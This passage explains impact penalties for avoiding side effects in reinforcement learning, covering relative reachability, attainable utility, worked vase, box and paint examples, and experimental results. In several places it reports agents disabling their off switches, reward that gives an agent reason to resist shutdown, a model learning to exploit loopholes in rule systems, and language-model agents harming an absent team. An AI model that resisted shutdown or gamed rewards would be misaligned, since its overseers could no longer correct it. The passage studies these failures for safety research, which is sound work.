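By 2020 Krakovna favoured a baseline in which the agent does nothing from the start, combined with a task reward for every state in which the vase is intact, so that the agent has a reason to keep it intact. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021), Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans object that an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing its task has a reason to resist shutdown. They add that many tasks have no distinct completed state.

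### Twenty states in a room

The choice of baseline makes no difference to the first action in a room where nothing changes by itself. Suppose the room contains a vase, which is intact or broken, and a box, which can stand in ten positions. If the description records nothing else, there are 20 states, and at the start the agent can reach all of them. With undiscounted reachability, the penalties before multiplying by λ are:

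| Action | States lost | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the vase | the 10 with an intact vase | 10/20 = 0.5 |
| Jamming the box in a corner | the 18 with the box elsewhere | 18/20 = 0.9 |

The penalty for jamming the box is almost twice the penalty for breaking the vase, even if the vase is an heirloom and nobody cares where the box is. If the description records only whether the box is in the corner, there are four states, each accident loses two of them, and both penalties are 0.5. If the description instead keeps the ten box positions and adds twenty places where an intact vase can stand, there are 210 states. Breaking the vase then loses 200 of them, for a penalty of 0.95, while the penalty for jamming the box is still 0.9. The ranking of the two accidents therefore depends on how finely the designer describes each object.

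The penalty is additive over states but not over objects. In the original description, breaking the vase leaves half the states reachable, and jamming the box leaves a tenth. Doing both leaves a twentieth, so the penalty is 0.95, although the separate penalties of 0.5 and 0.9 add up to 1.4. Once the box has jammed, breaking the vase adds only 0.05 to the penalty, a tenth of what it would have added before.

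### The last vase

In an appendix to their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues work through a case with two vases and four states. Breaking the first vase loses two of the four states, for a penalty of 0.5. By the same rule, breaking the second loses one more state and adds a penalty of 0.25. With ten vases, breaking the last adds about 0.001. With a hundred, the total penalty for breaking all of them is just under 1. Relative reachability does distinguish one broken vase from a hundred, as they intended, but the penalty for a hundred is only about twice as large.

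If the vases are identical and someone needs one for flowers, losing the first hardly matters, but losing the second matters a great deal. Vases then have diminishing returns, like the heaters in the cold room, but the penalty is larger for the first loss, as if the vases were worth more together than apart. Suppose λ is 3, the baseline is stepwise, and a shortcut through a vase earns 1 point. With both vases intact, the agent goes around, because the penalty for breaking one would be 1.5. If one is already broken, the agent breaks the other, because the penalty is only 0.75.

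### Tests on small grids

Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability, attainable utility and the simpler unreachability penalty with each baseline. The agents learned by trial and error on small grids, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 runs. Two of the grids contained the sushi and the vase on a belt. In a third, a box blocked the way to the goal, and the shortest route pushed it into a corner for good, while a slightly longer one left it movable. These are the results for discounted relative reachability, counting only losses:

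| Grid | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | takes the sushi | leaves it | leaves it |
| Vase on a belt | saves the vase | saves it, then puts it back | saves the vase |
| Box | keeps it movable | keeps it movable | keeps it movable |

Undiscounted relative reachability avoided offsetting even with the inaction baseline. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so it incurred no penalty and the agent had nothing to undo. With the stepwise baseline, attainable utility did about as well as relative reachability. The unreachability penalty failed on the box grid with every baseline. Whichever way the agent pushes the box, the agent ends up on the other side of it and can't restore the starting state, so both routes incurred the maximum penalty.

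In a fourth grid, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached the goal. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch when the relative reachability penalty counted only losses, but not when it counted gains too, probably because staying on only adds to what the agent can reach.

An agent with no penalty already did well on the sushi and vase grids, scoring 0.8 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour. Those grids therefore test whether a penalty creates new problems, and only the box grid tests whether it prevents a side effect that would otherwise occur. The researchers also chose λ for each grid by trying eight values from 0.1 to 300 and keeping the one that best matched the designer's true preferences, but a designer who could score behaviour that way would need a penalty much less.

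The usual advice is to start with a high λ and lower it until the agent begins to act. Lindner and colleagues warn that one reduction could take the agent straight from doing nothing to doing harm. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which builds on attainable utility, instead adjusts the weight while the agent operates and gives formal guarantees on the rate of violations.

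### Weights, groups and similar states

Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state its own weight, perhaps learned from human feedback. In the room with ten box positions, breaking the vase gets a larger penalty than jamming the box when each state with an intact vase has more than nine times the weight of each state with a broken one.

Weights can't solve the problem of the last vase, however. Let w₂ be the weight of the state with both vases intact, and let w_L and w_R be the weights of the states with only the left or only the right one intact. Breaking the left vase first costs w₂ + w_L, and breaking the right one afterwards costs w_R. For the second loss to cost more in either order, we would need

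w_R > w₂ + w_L and w_L > w₂ + w_R.

Adding the two inequalities gives 0 > 2w₂, so w₂ must be negative. A negative weight would reward the agent for making it impossible to have both vases.

Grouping states works better. If the description records only how many vases are intact, there are three states, and each broken vase adds a penalty of one third. If it records only whether any vase is intact, the first broken vase adds no penalty and the second adds 0.5. Krakovna and colleagues define a gradual version for large worlds, in which reaching a state similar to y counts as partly reaching y. If the three states with at least one intact vase count as perfectly similar to one another and completely unlike the state with none, the first broken vase adds no penalty and the second adds 0.75.

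Both repairs require someone to decide that one vase is as good as two. Developers face the same problem when they decide which answers count as near-copies. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Krakovna recommended making the description as coarse as possible while still capturing the differences people care about. An agent trained on household tasks might learn suitable features by itself, though Krakovna had not tried this.

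### One unknown future task

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues later gave a reason for averaging over states. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), they argue that side effects matter because the agent may later receive another task in the same environment. They assume that there is one future task, which is to reach a single goal state, and that every state is equally likely to be the goal.

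To prevent interference, the agent gets credit for a goal only to the extent that a reference agent starting from the baseline could also reach it. When outcomes are certain, the credit for goal y is the smaller of the two reachabilities, which equals

R(b; y) − max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0).

The agent can't affect the first term if the baseline is inaction from the start, and the second term, averaged over all goals, is relative reachability. The two methods therefore create the same incentives when outcomes are certain. Neither specifies how to handle chance, such as a visitor who knocks over the vase one time in ten.

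Under this interpretation, the average over states is an expected value, which is easier to justify than a sum over parts. But the assumption about future tasks is implausible. In the room with 20 states, it implies that nine tasks in ten require the box to be out of the corner and half require a broken vase. It also excludes tasks such as "have at least one vase ready", which any of several states would satisfy. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the likely tasks from people.

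Their tests included a vase in the agent's path, the box grid and two harder grids where boxes stood in the way of coins. The figures are average side effects per run:

| Method | Vase | Box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reward for reversibility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, neural network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

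The network makes the method feasible on the largest grid, but using it leads to about one side effect per run. The network learned from goals sampled from states the agent had visited, so unvisited states had no weight.

### Doing without human values

The main defence of equal weights is that an impact penalty should work without anyone having to specify what people value. But equal weights depend on the description, as the room example shows, so they are less neutral than they seem. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna conceded that a useful penalty probably can't be independent of human values.

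A very detailed description doesn't help. In a 2019 forum discussion, *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, Krakovna's main worry was that things nobody cares about, such as the positions of air molecules, would dominate the penalty. Adding a lamp that the agent can always switch on and off doubles the number of states but leaves every penalty unchanged. Details that every action changes permanently are the problem. Suppose any walk across the room permanently disturbs ten specks of dust, and the description records each speck as disturbed or undisturbed. The penalty for the walk alone is then 0.9990, and breaking the vase on the way raises it only to 0.9995. Limiting what the agent can perceive would remove the dust from the description, but might also remove a poisonous gas.

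Krakovna replies that a penalty only needs to be easier to design than a full account of human values. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, give two reasons to expect this. People who disagree about whether an action is good may still agree that its effects are large, and overestimating an effect only makes the agent more cautious than necessary. When people disagree about the size of an effect, a designer can use the highest estimate instead of adding or averaging all the estimates.

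But ranking harms by size alone can put them in the wrong order. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized according to the mass of the plant's waste. The agent will choose a process that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen, and the only values of λ that prevent this also shut the plant down.

Extra caution can also make agents less helpful. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested a penalty on language-model agents that grant one another favours, some of which harm an absent team. The penalty applied directly to this harm rather than to lost options. Among the favours designed to tempt agents into causing harm, the harm rate fell from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, but the share of favours granted also fell, from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent.

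## Attainable utility preservation, or adding up small changes

Attainable utility preservation penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals, called auxiliary goals, whereas relative reachability penalizes it for losing access to states. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli designed the method in *Conservative Agency* (2019) for people who expect to correct a faulty reward after watching the agent work. A corrected reward can redirect a factory robot that has gone to the wrong place, but it won't help if the robot has already smashed the equipment. Nobody knows in advance what the corrected reward will be, so the agent should stay able to pursue many different ones.

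### One penalty, two sums

Each auxiliary goal has its own reward function. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest discounted total of reward i that the agent can still earn if it takes action a in state s, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing for one step. At each step, the agent receives

task reward − λ · change / scale,

where

- change = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, ∅)| + |Q₂(s, a) − Q₂(s, ∅)| + …
- scale = Q₁(s, ∅) + Q₂(s, ∅) + …

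Suppose the agent could earn 10 on one goal and 30 on another after doing nothing, but 6 and 31 after pushing a crate. The absolute changes are 4 and 1 and the scale is 40, so the penalty for pushing the crate is (5/40)λ = 0.125λ.

This formula sums over goals. Reinforcement learning introduces a second sum, over steps, because the agent maximises its return, which adds up the penalties from the whole run.

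Gains count as much as losses, because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown.

### Ten goals that are really one

Like the average over states, the sum over goals would amount to an expected value if the corrected goal were equally likely to be any of the auxiliary goals. But Turner and colleagues don't assume that the corrected goal is one of them. They argue that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together, so preserving some of them usually preserves the rest.

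Adding near-copies of an auxiliary goal changes the penalties. Suppose one auxiliary goal needs an intact vase, another needs a movable box, and the agent could earn 10 on each. Breaking the vase and jamming the box each have a penalty of 10/20 = 0.5, before multiplying by λ. If the designer adds nine slightly different goals that also need the box, the penalty for jamming it rises to 100/110, or 0.91, and the penalty for breaking the vase falls to 0.09. Multiplying the original box goal's rewards by 10 would have the same effect, just as multiplying Ann's utilities by 10 gives her ten times the influence on a group's choice.

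A sum can also hide the complete loss of one goal. With ten goals worth 10 each, making one impossible gives a penalty of 10/100 = 0.1, the same as lowering all ten by 1. With a hundred such goals, the penalty is only 0.01. A designer who lengthens the list to make the agent more careful therefore reduces the penalty for making any one goal impossible, unless λ rises too.

These problems matter less if the agent's prospects on different goals rise and fall together, because an action that ruins its prospects on one goal then damages its prospects on most of the others. But in that case the designer hardly needs a long list of goals.

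### Charging for every step

This example isolates the sum over steps by using a single goal and omitting the scale and discounting. Suppose opening a door lowers the reward the agent could obtain from 10 to 8, and closing it restores the 10. Each action adds a penalty of 2, because gains count as well as losses. An agent that closes the door behind it therefore receives a total penalty of 4, while one that leaves it open receives 2. Penalizing both changes is useful when the agent has rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, since putting the vase back would add to the penalty, but it also discourages the agent from tidying up.

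The penalty for a reversible action is usually small, because the reward the agent could earn already accounts for its ability to reverse the action. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) proves that, for auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1, moving between two states changes the value of a goal by at most 1 if the agent can get from either state to the other in one step. An irreversible move can change it by almost 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 when γ is 0.996. Even so, the penalties for 250 harmless moves can add up to as much as the penalty for one disaster.

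Suppose the agent has ten units of paint, each of which adds 1 to the reward it could earn on the goal. Without scaling, using one unit at each of ten steps gives a total penalty of 10, the same as spilling all the paint at once. That is right if only the total loss matters. The scaling in the 2019 formula, however, divides each loss by the amount left before it. The penalty for using the paint gradually is then 1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1/1 = 2.93, while the penalty for spilling it is 10/10 = 1. The 2020 version avoids this by dividing by the number of goals.

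The penalty for using a unit also doesn't depend on how much paint has already been used. If each unit earns a task reward of 1.5 and incurs a penalty of 1, the agent gains 0.5 at every step and uses all ten, even if the last few are the ones people need most. A limit of 2 on each step's loss would block the spill but allow the gradual loss. A limit of 5 on the total loss would stop the agent halfway.

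Comparing single steps also misses delayed effects. In an example from Turner and colleagues, the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, which earns 1 point a step, and an off switch will shut the agent down unless the agent disables it within two steps. With γ at 0.996, the agent can earn 250 points if it disables the switch now. If it waits one step, it can still earn 249, because it can disable the switch at the next step. The penalty for disabling the switch now is therefore only 1, even though the agent would be shut down if it never did so.

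The solution, as with the vase dropped from a high building, is to compare the futures that follow from each choice if the agent then does nothing more. The agent stays on in one future and shuts down in the other, so it gets a large penalty for disabling the switch. Naiff and Goel point out that these futures must be long enough to include the delayed effect.

### Gridworlds and SafeLife

The 2019 experiments used five small grids, each with one thing the agent had to avoid: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to someone. The attainable utility agents had 30 random auxiliary goals.

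| Method | Grids passed | Failed on |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2 | crate, person, off switch |
| Relative reachability | 3 | off switch, vase |
| Attainable utility, full method | 5 | none |
| – compared with the starting state | 3 | off switch, pallet |
| – compared with inaction from the start | 4 | vase |
| – counting only losses | 4 | off switch |
| – single-step comparison, no model of the environment | 4 | off switch |

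This is not strong evidence for using goals instead of states. Relative reachability failed because it counted only losses and compared the world with inaction from the start. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five grids with their choices on both points.

The experiments support the idea that prospects on different goals change together, because five random goals were enough on the crate grid. They also showed that agents with λ above 1 never finished the task, which was a side effect of the scale. Reaching the goal cell ended the run and reduced what the agent could earn on every auxiliary goal to zero. The change then equalled the scale, so finishing the task was worth 1 − λ.

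Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley introduced a much harder test in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells in that game live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. They wrote that relative reachability and attainable utility needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments like SafeLife's.

Turner and colleagues did so the following year, using a single auxiliary goal. A network learned to compress the agent's view into one number, and that number served as the auxiliary reward, although nobody had chosen it to mean anything. The agents earned task rewards for building or removing certain patterns, and the side effects were disturbances to green cells, which the task reward ignored. These are the results relative to the same kind of agent without a penalty:

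| Task | Side effects | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 27.8% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

With a simpler penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state, agents caused fewer side effects on the second and third tasks but earned less reward. On the last task, where the grid changed by itself, they usually earned nothing.

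In further tests on the first task, one auxiliary goal worked well, but four or eight worked worse, which surprised the researchers. More goals had helped on the small grids. Success with one goal fits the idea that an agent's prospects for different goals move together, but it also means that the main SafeLife results don't test the sum over goals. They don't test whether adding over steps is right either. The agents were penalized at every step, but the measure of side effects compared only the final grid with how it would have looked without the agent, so an agent that destroyed a pattern and rebuilt it exactly would have had a perfect score.

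Raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agents more cautious, and raising it further stopped them from moving at all.

### Penalties for language-model agents

Recent work on language-model agents mostly penalizes specified harms instead of changes in what an agent could achieve. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, agents working in a shared code repository earned 10 points for each test they passed. Under the harm penalty, every active agent lost 10 points for each failed test belonging to an absent team, so the penalty was a sum over those failed tests.

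Harmful favours fell from about 34 to 17 per 100 tasks, while harmless ones rose from about 43 to 54, so favours became slightly rarer overall. Some agents switched to safer ways of helping. Without the penalty, one agent changed a shared function to produce ten-character codes for every team. With the penalty, it added an optional setting and left the old length as the default. Another agent made a harmless change without the penalty, but only endorsed the proposal when the penalty applied.

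A larger penalty might not have prevented the remaining harm. Agents earned nothing for favours, so a harmful one could only lower the helper's score. They still did harmful favours, which suggests that they often failed to foresee the damage. Feedback on which change had broken which test, without any penalty, reduced harmful favours to 18 per 100 tasks and raised harmless ones to 69. The penalty condition also included repeated reports of harm, so the lost points may not explain all of its effect.

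Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built simulations of 32 real sets of rules whose loopholes regulators or others had later identified, and trained a model to write high-scoring strategies. In a social media simulation, for example, views earned points, while a suspended account lost 100. During training, the researchers multiplied all the penalties by 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 or 20 and left the rewards unchanged. Heavier penalties delayed the first successful loophole but hardly changed the share of known loopholes that the model eventually found. Even at 20 times the original penalties, it found most of them.

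One likely reason is that increasing the penalty weight has no effect on a loophole that triggers no penalty. For example, in a simulation where an airline could confiscate the frequent-flyer miles of travellers who skipped the last leg of a flight to save money, the model's strategy advised travellers not to link their frequent-flyer accounts to such bookings. The training method also limits the effect of a heavier penalty, because it rewards strategies for their rank within a group and for beating the best score so far. Multiplying the penalties therefore matters only when it changes the order of scores.

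*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* adjusts the weight after each action by the rule

new λ = old λ + η · (loss − α),

where the loss lies between 0 and 1, α is the average loss that the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With η at 0.3 and α at 0.05, a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.285 and each safe action lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 safe actions to cancel one failure. If a high enough λ always makes the agent choose a safe default action, the long-run average loss can't exceed α. But this limits the rate of harm and not the total. A rate of 5 per cent still allows about 500 failures in 10,000 actions, and the paper notes that the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes.

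### Maximums, budgets and steeper penalties

The sum over goals has two simple alternatives. Naiff and Goel describe impact measures that use the largest change in any one feature or utility function. A designer could also square each change before adding, which makes the penalty rise faster than the damage. The table shows the penalties for ten goals worth 10 each, without a scale:

| Rule | One goal loses 10 | All ten lose 1 | All ten lose 10 |
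|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Maximum | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Sum of squares | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |

Taking the maximum change or summing the squared changes would penalize ruining one goal more than a slight loss on all ten. The maximum also ignores copies, so adding nine more box goals would not change the penalty. However, it gives an action that ruins all ten goals at once the same penalty as an action that ruins only one. A single badly chosen goal can also determine the penalty. Summing squares penalizes ruining ten goals more than ruining one, but it still counts ten copies of a goal ten times.

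Over steps, the effect of squaring depends on what the designer squares. These are the results for the paint and the door, again for a single goal:

| Rule | Spill ten units | Use one unit at a time | Open and close the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of changes | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Sum of squared changes | 100 | 10 | 8 |
| Square of the total | 100 | 100 | 16 |
| Difference between start and end | 10 | 10 | 0 |
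| Limit of 2 per step | blocked | allowed | allowed |
| Budget of 5 for the run | blocked | stops after 5 | allowed |

Squaring each step's change encourages the agent to do the same damage slowly. If the total change is squared instead, each further unit adds more to the penalty than the one before. With a weight of 0.2, the first five units of paint add 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8. If each unit brings a reward of 1.5, the agent stops after four, whereas with the plain sum it used all ten. The designer has to choose the weight in both cases, but when the penalty for each further unit keeps rising, it eventually exceeds a steady reward.

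Penalizing the difference between the start and end states removes the penalty for closing the door. Naiff and Goel describe a 2022 proposal that does this by penalizing any increase in the agent's distance from a baseline at each step and rewarding any decrease equally, so that the intermediate terms cancel. If the baseline is a world without the agent, the reward encourages offsetting again. Naiff and Goel argue that offsetting is often desirable in the short term, as with the door, but that reversing an old change can harm people who have since come to rely on it.

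A budget limits gradual losses no matter how much reward they bring. The agent must track how much of the budget it has used, since the same action may be allowed early in a run and forbidden later. With a budget of 5, the first five units of damage carry no penalty, so the agent has no reason to avoid pointless damage within that limit unless the designer also keeps a small penalty. The budget also applies only to a single run, so if the losses are permanent, ten runs can do 50 units of damage.

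Hard constraints remove the exchange rate between task reward and harm. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) trains agents to maximise one reward first and use a second only to choose among the policies that are best by the first, and shows how to impose safety constraints this way. Giving the attainable utility penalty absolute priority would be too strict, because doing nothing always has a penalty of zero and almost any useful action has a positive one. A limit on the loss for each goal is more practical. If no goal worth 10 may lose more than 5 over the run, the agent can't ruin one of ten goals or spill the paint, but it can lower all ten by 1.

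A constraint that is too broad also rules out harmless help. In a separate run of *The Helpful Agent Problem*, a rule required agents to make only the changes their own tasks needed. This eliminated favours, but the agents who needed help completed none of their tasks. In a run where a reviewer who approved only safe changes was always available, agents also stopped doing favours, but those who needed help passed 93 per cent of their tests.
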